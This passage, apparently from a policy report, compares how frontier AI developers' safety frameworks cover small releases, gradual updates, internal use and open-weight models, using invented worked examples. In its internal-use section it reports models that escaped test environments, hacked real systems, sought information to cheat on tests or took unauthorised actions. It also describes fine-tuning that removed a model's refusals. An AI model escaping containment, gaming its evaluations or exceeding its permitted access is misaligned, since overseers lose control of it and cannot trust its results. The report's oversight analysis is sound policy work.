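| Small releases | Full assessment optional for small, private releases if Google accepts the risk | Preliminary assessment before a percentage-limited test if the model is likely to be more dangerous than earlier ones; no public report for vetted outsiders alone |

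Google's exemption for small releases, which appears in a footnote, is narrow. Google may skip the assessment for a release to a few trusted testers, for example, but only after deciding that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a capability threshold.

Under these rules, Google would have to assess a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro before opening it to the public, whatever it called the launch, because a free service open to anyone is neither small nor private. But the framework would not necessarily require a model card. Its disclosure section covers sharing information with governments and other organisations, and does not promise a public report at launch. Meta does promise a public report, "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", though critics and companies could easily disagree about whether 22 days is timely.

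The rules are also somewhat better suited to a model like GPT-4.1. Google's definition of a frontier model includes models whose general abilities are "near" those of its other models, and Google may also run the less demanding check on models behind the frontier. Meta covers any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and any model likely to be as advanced as one it has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. This last criterion still applies when a rival has released a better model, which avoids the main weakness of the Seoul definition.

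OpenAI has changed less. On 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability, the company still linked to the April 2025 version of its framework. That version lets OpenAI decide what counts as "frontier", so the company could give the same answer about another model like GPT-4.1.

### Five small updates

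A rule about "material" improvements can miss a series of small ones. Suppose (with invented figures) that a model launches after a full assessment, scoring 50 on a test of biological weapons knowledge where the capability threshold is 70. The developer treats a gain of 5 points or more as material, and then releases five updates worth 4 points each. Together the updates bring the model to the threshold, although none of them counts as material.

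| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over launch version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 50 | | |
| Update 1 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Update 4 | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Update 5 | 70 | 4 | 20 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous version, it never finds a material gain, and the model reaches the threshold without having had a full assessment since launch.

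If it compares each update with the last version it assessed, update 2 triggers an assessment because it scores 8 points higher than the launch version. The baseline then moves to 58, and update 4 triggers another assessment. This method is much better, but the baseline is now 66, so update 5 can still reach the threshold with a gain of only 4 points.

In general, if *m* is the smallest gain that counts as material and each update is compared with the previous version, *n* updates can add almost *n* × *m* points without an assessment. Comparing each update with the last assessed version instead keeps the unassessed gain below *m*, however many updates there are. The developer can allow for that gain by acting at least *m* points early, which here means at 65. Update 4 would then set off the alarm before the model reached 70.

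Google's framework has both parts of this solution. Google compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment. (The glossary entry names this baseline, although its example is a model reaching a threshold that "the previous version" had not.) Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model reaches the main ones before the next assessment.

At update 2, Google could decide that a model 12 points short of the threshold was still acceptable and skip the full assessment. That would do little harm, because the baseline would stay at 50 and the measured gain would keep growing. A greater weakness is that the lighter check relies heavily on general benchmarks. If a developer fine-tuned a model on virology papers, its biology score might rise by 20 points while its general scores barely changed. The quick tests for dangerous abilities could catch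 this, but Google only says it "may" run them.

Meta's rules are harder to apply to the example. Meta presumes that a non-material change leaves the model's risk rating unchanged, and it keeps the same safeguards. It compares an update's computing power with the total used for the last version that had a published report, so small additions accumulate. If each update used 4% of the original amount, the fifth would bring the increase to 20%, and Meta would have to decide whether that was "substantial". The framework gives no baseline for abilities.

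Crossing a risk threshold also triggers a report, but Meta would first have to notice that the model had crossed it. Its best chance to notice might be the trial on a small share of users that often precedes an update. Meta promises a preliminary assessment before such a trial if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier models, and it sets no minimum size for the improvement.

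Read literally, OpenAI's clause on unexpectedly capable updates would not cover any of the five updates if OpenAI had planned each 4-point gain. Anthropic, by contrast, promises periodic risk reports on all its publicly deployed models, whether or not anyone thinks the latest update was important. These reports would eventually reveal the accumulated gain, though perhaps months after the model crossed the threshold.

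Comparing with an older version also makes change easier to measure. If a score can be off by 3 points in either direction, noise could explain a 4-point difference between two versions but not a 20-point one. A developer that compares each version only with the one before it could honestly report no clear change five times in a row, even if those changes added up to 20 points.

Companies often improve a model gradually without renaming it. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4.1 launch post that it had "gradually incorporated" many of the new model's improvements in coding, instruction following and intelligence into GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and would continue to do so. ChatGPT users therefore got many of the improvements that programmers got in GPT-4.1, but in a model that kept its old name.

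### The incentive to relabel

Each boundary gives a developer a reason to prefer one description of a launch over another. Suppose a safety report needs three more weeks of work and each week of delay costs the developer $10 million in lost business (these figures are also invented). If an experimental launch needs no report, calling the launch experimental is worth up to $30 million, even though the label changes neither the model nor who can use it. Business customers may avoid a product that sounds unfinished, but the developer can remove the label once the report is ready.

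This also gives developers a perverse incentive to open a model to the public before they finish testing it, because they can then publish the safety report later instead of on launch day. The public then gets access when it knows least about the model.

None of this proves that Google chose the word "experimental" to postpone its report. Companies have other reasons to warn customers that a product may change, and Google did limit what users could do with the preview. But OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4.5 preview, so the label alone does not explain Google's delay.

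The parliamentarians define deployment by who can use the model, so developers would no longer gain an advantage by calling a launch experimental. Their definition would also have covered Quasar, which the public used while it had no proper name or known developer. But the definition alone would not have led to a system card for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's objection was about the model rather than whether it had been deployed. A system card would have required either the letter's other demand, for reports on all releases, or a definition of "frontier" that the developer does not control.

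A developer can also present a large improvement as an update. Google's rule limits this because it is based on the foundational training run rather than the product's name. But a model can improve a great deal in later stages of training and still count as the same model, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on the check on later versions.

### The case for lighter tests

Besides cost, developers have a safety reason not to repeat every test for every release. Some updates fix safety problems, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, and delaying them for a full assessment would keep users on the less safe version for longer.

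Testing near-identical versions can also be wasteful. GPT-5's thinking-pro version is its thinking version with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. OpenAI considered the safety results for the thinking version "strong proxies" and did not repeat those evaluations. That is reasonable for tests of, say, whether the model refuses harmful requests, but less convincing for tests of dangerous abilities, because extra computation at run time can increase them.

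Developers can argue that a limited preview is itself a kind of test, because trusted outsiders find faults that the developer's own staff missed, and do so while few people have access. Meta promises to include what it learns from early deployments in the report it publishes with the wide release. A rule that required a full report before such trials might lead developers to skip them and release directly to the public.

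The danger of a small release depends on who gets access. A trial with one percent of a service's billion users would reach ten million unvetted people. If one person in a million would try to use the model for an attack, the trial would include about ten of them, whereas even a randomly chosen group of 100 would be unlikely to include any. It therefore makes sense for Meta to require a preliminary assessment before trials limited to a percentage of users, and for Google to exempt only releases that are both small and private.

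## Models used inside a company before or without release

Rules about previews and updates apply once someone outside the company can use a model. Developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before that, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A framework whose duties begin at release does not cover that period.

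### Dangers that don't need a release

Safeguards against misuse by customers can sensibly start at release, because an unreleased model has no customers. But three other dangers start as soon as a model works.

The first risk is theft. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the safeguards the developer planned to add at launch, and the weights are as useful to the thief a week before launch as a week after.

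Unreleased models can also do damage by taking actions nobody intended, because staff give them access to code, servers and sometimes the internet. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Some of OpenAI's models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test (Fortune, 2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic's current policy raises the more serious possibility that models used widely inside an AI company could manipulate the training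 of their successors, or the evidence about whether they are safe.

Finally, a developer can use a model to speed up AI research, which could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. One sign Anthropic watches for is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating research. A company could reach that rate without releasing anything. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

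### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a powerful model that only its developer had. Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, the day that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work.

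| Step | What Anthropic did | What its policy required |
|---|---|---|
| Before staff use | 24-hour alignment review | The clause on internal models required reports, not a review before use |
| Staff use, from 24 February | Used early versions widely | Coverage in a risk report if Anthropic determined that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models; a published discussion within 30 days of that determination |
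| Announcement, 7 April | Published a system card and a separate report on alignment risk | A discussion of how the model changed earlier risk findings, if this counted as public deployment |
| No general release | Limited access to partners | Nothing; Anthropic chose this itself |

The 30 days ran from the date Anthropic determined that the model posed significant extra risks, not from the first day of staff use. Anthropic published in time if it made that determination on or after 8 March, but would have been 12 days late if it had made it on 24 February. The rule set no deadline for the determination, so it put no firm limit on how long a dangerous model could stay in use without a public report.

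Anthropic's first risk report, from February, covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may not have known by then how much more dangerous Mythos Preview was, since it says its testing demonstrated the leap in hacking ability. But it was worried enough to hold a special review, and a stricter rule could have made that worry a reason to report.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release largely to the model's skill at hacking. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. A footnote adds that Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to withhold the model. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks by a model's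 users. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk in the listed areas to be low, although it rated the risk from misalignment as higher than for any earlier model. The policy therefore covered the model but not the danger that worried Anthropic most, and the company withheld the model on its own judgement.

The partner release also fits badly into the policy's two categories, "publicly deployed" and "internally deployed". Anthropic writes in the system card that it decided to release the model to a small number of partners, but in a footnote it writes that "the model has not been released". This made little difference in April, because Anthropic published a system card anyway, its first for a model that it had not made generally available, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could exploit the ambiguity.

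### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

A boundary can also fail because its wording is unclear. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The complaint was about a released model, but a developer faces the same dangers when only its own staff have access to the model.

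*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both readings. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cyber ability. OpenAI replied that it requires them only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

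| Model | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber ability and long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cyber ability only | Safeguards required | Not required |
| Long-range autonomy only | Not required by this clause | Not required by this clause |

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

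OpenAI's reading is a reasonable way to design a rule, because a model that is good at hacking but loses track of a task after ten minutes is less likely to sabotage anything than one that can work unsupervised for days. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

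In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated it as High to be cautious. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, but concluded that the model did not meet that condition. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been triggered.

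Requiring two conditions also makes a rule more likely to miss models because of measurement errors. Suppose each test correctly identifies 80% of the models that have the ability it measures, and the tests' errors are independent. A rule based on cyber ability alone would cover 80% of the models that have both abilities. A rule requiring a positive result on both tests would cover only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

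The wording mattered legally because a California law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when needed. Such enforcement gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write vague scope conditions, which are harder to break.

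### What the frameworks require for internal models

The four largest American developers now all have some rule about internal models, but the rules differ in what triggers them.

| Developer | What triggers a duty | The duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those it has analysed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days |
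| Google (April 2026) | A model reaches a capability threshold | Protect the weights; for research automation, also apply safeguards to "high-risk" internal use |
| Meta (April 2026) | Internal use of frontier models | Regularly assess catastrophic risk; give authorities a summary "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model under development reaches a Critical threshold | Apply safeguards during development, whatever the release plans |

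Google separates the risks most clearly. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. If it reaches a threshold for automating AI research, Google also requires safeguards for high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. Google's reason is that different kinds of deployment could lead to severe harm in the two cases. In both cases, Google requires protection of the weights whether or not the model is released.

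This division matches the dangers fairly well, but it assumes that employees won't misuse the model. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. Once models can automate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders could not use them to cause a catastrophe, and it suggests controls that would apply to everyone, including the chief executive. It does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own.

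Google's timing is weaker, because internal use may need safeguards months before the full assessment that precedes an external release. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it may judge research automation by how much its own research is speeding up. That evidence would be available before a release, but Google sets no deadline for examining it.

Meta has the broadest trigger, since it promises regular assessments whether or not a model has reached a threshold. It also promises faster updates if dangerous abilities increase at an unprecedented rate. The public may still learn little, because Meta will share what it learned from internal use only in its public reports on models it releases.

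OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the High level, but "irrespective of deployment plans" at the Critical level. When Astra neared the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls. But a developer that waits for the Critical level will have been using a very capable model internally for some time before the rule applies.

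Anthropic's clause has changed since Mythos Preview. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared an internal model with its public models and counted risks from any of the policy's thresholds. In the current version, 3.4, it counts only risks from misalignment and automated research. An internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens would no longer need a report for that reason alone. This is defensible if the main danger from such a model is misuse by customers, but it leaves out misuse by staff or by anyone who steals the weights.

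The baseline has changed too. Suppose (with invented scores) that Anthropic's public models have a risk score of 3 and that it has published an analysis of an internal model that scores 6. It then builds another internal model that also scores 6. Version 3.0 would cover the new model, because 6 is well above 3. Version 3.4 would not, because Anthropic has already published an analysis of an equally risky model. The newer rule avoids repetitive reports, but two models with the same overall risk can be dangerous in different ways, and outsiders would hear about only the first model.

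A developer's obligations for an internal model depend heavily on what triggers its framework. Suppose only a developer's staff can use an expert hacking model like Mythos Preview. Google would have to protect the weights but would not need safeguards against misuse by its employees. Meta would include the model in its regular assessments, because cybersecurity is one of its three risk areas. OpenAI's development safeguards would apply only if the model were Critical. Anthropic would not have to report on the model's hacking ability, but might have to report on misalignment, because a model that is good at hacking can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

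### Reviews before each stage

Some developers have begun to add checks between stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. When staff start to use a model, OpenAI focuses on alignment tests and close monitoring, and at external deployment it adds protection against misuse at scale. A 2026 report in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, adds that training now runs without an internet connection and that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

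OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, amid growing reports of AI agents getting into sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly, and resumed at the start of October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior managers would review the documents, and each could veto the run, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Coverage would then begin during training, before staff use the model or the company releases it.

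OpenAI described these as initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them. Until it does, they are weaker than a commitment in the Preparedness Framework, because a company can change an operating practice without publishing a revised document.

Anthropic has also started to delay internal use. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the general release of new frontier models and limited staff use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. This is longer than the one-day review before staff began using Mythos Preview, though it applies to a narrower use. Johnson also reports that outside evaluators, including METR, now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so some outsiders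 can examine a model well before the public hears of it.

Each extra stage creates another label that a company can apply too broadly. If "research" needs fewer checks than "internal deployment", a manager has a reason to describe a thousand engineers' daily use of a model as research. A count of the people and automated agents that use the model, and a list of the systems it can reach, would be harder to manipulate than a stage's name.

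### Reporting under American and European rules

Lawmakers have started to require reports on internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues found that three sets of rules cover such use: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under all three, developers must plan how to manage the risks of internal use, carry out the plan, and produce reports on their safeguards and the remaining risks.

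The guide proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. A developer would write one whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that the model was safe to deploy. The report could generally focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, which would keep the work manageable for a company with dozens of versions. Details about insider threats would go mainly to regulators in confidence, since publishing them could help a thief.

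This trigger is stricter than Anthropic's. The guide ties the report to deployment, whereas Anthropic has 30 days after determining that a model is risky enough. For Mythos Preview, the guide's rule would have called for a report around 24 February instead of 7 April. That report would have contained less evidence, because Anthropic had not yet learned much of what it later published. The best arrangement is probably a short report when staff start using the model and a fuller one some weeks later.

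Maheshwari and colleagues argue that such reports may be one of the few ways to catch these risks early, because outsiders see little of how companies use their best models. The reports still depend on what the company chooses to measure and disclose. Giving outside evaluators access would help check them.

### The incentive to keep a model private

A framework that covers only released models gives a developer a reason to keep its strongest model private for longer. Suppose that releasing a new model would bring in an extra $12 million a month but require $40 million of safeguards and testing, while internal use would require none (all figures are invented). The developer's staff will use the model either way, so the value of internal use doesn't affect the choice. Release is profitable only if the model stays competitive for more than 40 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.3 months.

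If the developer expects to replace the model after six months, release earns it 6 × 12 − 40 = $32 million. If the developer expects to replace the model after three months, release earns it 3 × 12 − 40 = −$4 million, so it does better to keep the model private. The incentive to avoid release therefore grows as AI progress speeds up, which is also when the internal use of models for AI research is most worrying.

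Now suppose that $25 million of the $40 million pays for protecting the weights and monitoring the model, and that the framework requires both as soon as staff use the model. The developer has to spend that money whether or not it releases the model. Release then costs only $15 million more, so even over three months it nets 36 − 15 = $21 million. Covering internal use makes the model safer while it is private and removes much of the developer's reason to keep it private.

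Developers have strong reasons to release models anyway, such as revenue, reputation and competition. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview while giving up general sales, so that model is not a good example of the perverse incentive. The greater worry is a company that says nothing about its best model, sells a weaker one, and uses the private model to get ahead in research.

The main reply is that a long period of internal testing is itself a safety measure. Staff are fewer than customers and easier to monitor, and a company can cut off their access quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

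Similarly, the most concerning behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview emerged only in monitored internal use after the 24-hour review, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in so short a time. A rule that demanded a complete assessment before any staff use would therefore require evidence that developers can get only from staff use. It might also push them to release sooner, with less testing.

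But the reply supports internal testing, not unreported internal use. Fifty monitored testers confined to a sandbox will find many of a model's faults at little risk. Using thousands of automated agents to write a company's production code will reveal more faults, but could also do far more harm. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends deploying models in stages, with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A framework could apply this by allowing small trials with few formalities and requiring a new review before the developer gives the model more users, more autonomy or access to more important systems.

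## Open-weight models and developers outside the frameworks

A staged rollout works because the developer can stop it at any stage. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because it cannot withdraw downloaded copies or see what people do with them. Some of the strongest open-weight models also come from developers that had not published a framework by December 2025.

### Why tests before release matter most

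Many of a closed model's safeguards are separate from the model itself. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* gives a typical list of safeguards: filters on users' requests and the model's answers, procedures for responding to jailbreaks, removal of dangerous training data, and training the model to behave safely and resist malicious fine-tuning. The filters and response procedures work only while Amazon runs the model, because someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

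The other safeguards stay with the weights, but attackers can undo some of them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model further by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

Mistakes also last longer in open-weight models. Suppose a company overlooks a dangerous ability that causes $5 million of damage a month (an invented figure) and discovers it after one month. If the model is closed, the company can switch the ability off, limiting the damage to $5 million. If the weights are public, the damage might continue for two years, until attackers move on to something better, and reach $120 million. In this example, a test that caught the ability before release would prevent 24 times as much damage for the open model.

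### gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

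Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it in biology and in hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on expert questions and on laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they gave it a terminal with hacking tools and trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

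They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models from three Chinese developers.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Worse on every test |
| Open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin; 3–5 points above DeepSeek on outside tests | No comparison |

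In the most realistic hacking exercises, which simulated whole networks, no model solved any of them without hints. Fine-tuning barely helped, because the original model already complied with the hacking tasks and its failures came mostly from general faults such as poor time management.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. The evidence supports this, since OpenAI had also judged o3 to be below High. But the margin may have been thin in biology, where OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model released that July, as High.

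OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. This error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Wallace and colleagues also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, which is a more serious limitation because attackers can download the weights years later and apply better methods than anyone had in August 2025.

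The study also gives some reason to doubt how well a common safeguard, removing biology data before training, works. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. Its o4-mini model was trained without that cut, but the two models did about equally well on biology tests once the researchers had removed both models' refusals.

### Three open models from autumn 2026

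The Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Its weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not list a framework from Moonshot, but the company took some of the steps a framework would include. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training and measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

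| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank and unusual for a model launch, though it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report. The 90.5% figure is probably a better guide to the worst case than 81%, because an attacker can train the released model on hacking material, and the uncut version gives some idea of what the same base model can do with that material. But few attackers could match Moonshot's data and computing power.

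K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, which more than doubled its hacking score without a new foundational training run. A rule that treated K3.1 Pro as a minor update to a model already on the market would have missed the largest change in the table.

Mistral AI, the French developer of Mistral Large 4, was one of the Seoul signatories that still had no framework ten months after their deadline, and Moonshot never promised to produce one.

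Amazon has a framework, and it released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) described Ergo as a "frontier" model, so it would struggle to argue that Ergo falls outside its commitments, as OpenAI argued about GPT-4.1. The framework requires Amazon to test a frontier model's maximum abilities before deployment and to publish information about the safety evaluation in connection with the launch.

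The main text of Amazon's framework has no separate rule for open weights, but its general deployment rule still limits open release. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must not deploy it until safeguards adequately reduce the risk, for example by preventing "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Hardly any safeguard could do that once attackers have the weights. If Amazon followed its framework, it must have judged Ergo to be below every threshold.

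However, a published framework is only modest evidence of safety. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve of them. The median score was about 18%, and a company combining the best practices of all its peers would score 54%.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Amazon tested Ergo against open and closed models. Two of the tests below use tasks that Amazon kept private so that no model could have trained on them.

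| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best current closed model | Best previous-generation closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| AI SWE (private, software engineering) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private, very long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 | 9.0 |

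Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models on all four tests, but only Kimi matched the current generation, and only on DeepSWE. This puts the best open models less than one generation behind, or months at the pace of development in 2026. The gap is much wider on very long tasks, which matter most for the risks from autonomous models.

Open-weight models may be about three months behind the leading American models at hacking. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In October, K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test. The tests differ, but K3 got almost the same score on both. If they are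 roughly comparable, K3.1 Pro was about as good at hacking in October as the leading American models had been in July. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro still trails the best closed models, which have also improved since July.

Safeguards on a closed model may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, unless the developers of open models hold back the same abilities. Defenders can still use that time to fix software.

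### How an outside release can loosen the rules inside

Some frameworks let a developer take rivals' models into account, so a release that no framework covers can reduce what a covered developer has to do. Google's framework does this most openly. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google decides whether the model's safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, based partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

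This could spread. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the threshold for safeguards is a danger score of 70, and the most dangerous public model scores 69.

1. A developer without a framework publishes the weights of a model that scores 72.
2. Google finishes a model that scores 75. Because a similar model is already available without safeguards, Google accepts weaker safeguards than it otherwise would have.
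3. Another company with a similar clause finishes a model that scores 78. It compares its model with Google's and also accepts weaker safeguards.

Each release raised the danger by only 3 points over the one before it, but together they moved the public frontier from 69 to 78. Google and the third company both followed their frameworks. The clause allows Google to reason this way but does not require it, since Google also considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often related harms have occurred.

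Google has a similar clause on protecting weights from theft. It can accept security below its recommended level if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Google probably has closed models in mind, but the clause doesn't exclude open-weight models, whose weights have no protection. Read literally, the clause would allow almost any level of security if a similar model had open weights.

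METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that METR does not necessarily endorse. Its summary limits the requirement to protect unreleased weights to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Presumably, this means a developer need not guard a model if anyone can already download a better one. That is reasonable for theft, because a thief would gain little. But a model can be worse in general and still be better at, say, designing pathogens, so the comparison should cover each dangerous ability separately. Regardless of what rivals have released, a developer following the template would not release the weights of a model that reached the template's tier for chemical and biological weapons.

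Amazon's framework makes the threshold itself relative to what is already available. A model crosses the biology or hacking threshold only if it gives attackers material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as its example of an existing tool but does not specify whether a rival's AI model counts. If rival models count, the release of K3.1 Pro raised the level of hacking ability that Ergo, released four weeks later, could have without crossing the threshold. Outsiders would find this shift harder to notice than the one in Google's version, because Amazon would report only that its model was below the threshold.

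Meta also compares each frontier model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies'. It promises to publish the reference class's results in its preparedness reports, so readers could check whether a comparison was fair. It also promises to update a report if a change, such as releasing a closed model's weights, materially alters its earlier risk assessment.

### Is added risk the right measure?

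The case for considering added risk, often called marginal risk, is that safeguards block some legitimate researchers and delay useful products, yet provide almost no protection if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Google makes the related point that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

This reasoning is sound for one company taking its rivals' behaviour as given, but it can lead several companies to a bad result. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and safeguards would cost each $20 million. The table gives the expected damage to the public (all figures are invented).

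| | Company B has safeguards | Company B has none |
|---|---|---|
| Company A has safeguards | $10 million | $100 million |
| Company A has none | $100 million | $110 million |

A's safeguards prevent $90 million of damage if B also has safeguards, well above their cost, but only $10 million if B has none, which makes them not worth buying. The same is true for B, so if each company expects the other to do nothing, neither will buy safeguards and the public will suffer $110 million of damage. Safeguards at both companies would have cost $40 million and cut the damage to $10 million.

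One developer's safeguards can be hard to justify while a rival's model lacks them. If both models are closed, the developers can solve this by agreeing to add safeguards together. But a rival that has published its model's weights can no longer add safeguards to that model, so other developers' safeguards remain hard to justify until the open model is obsolete.

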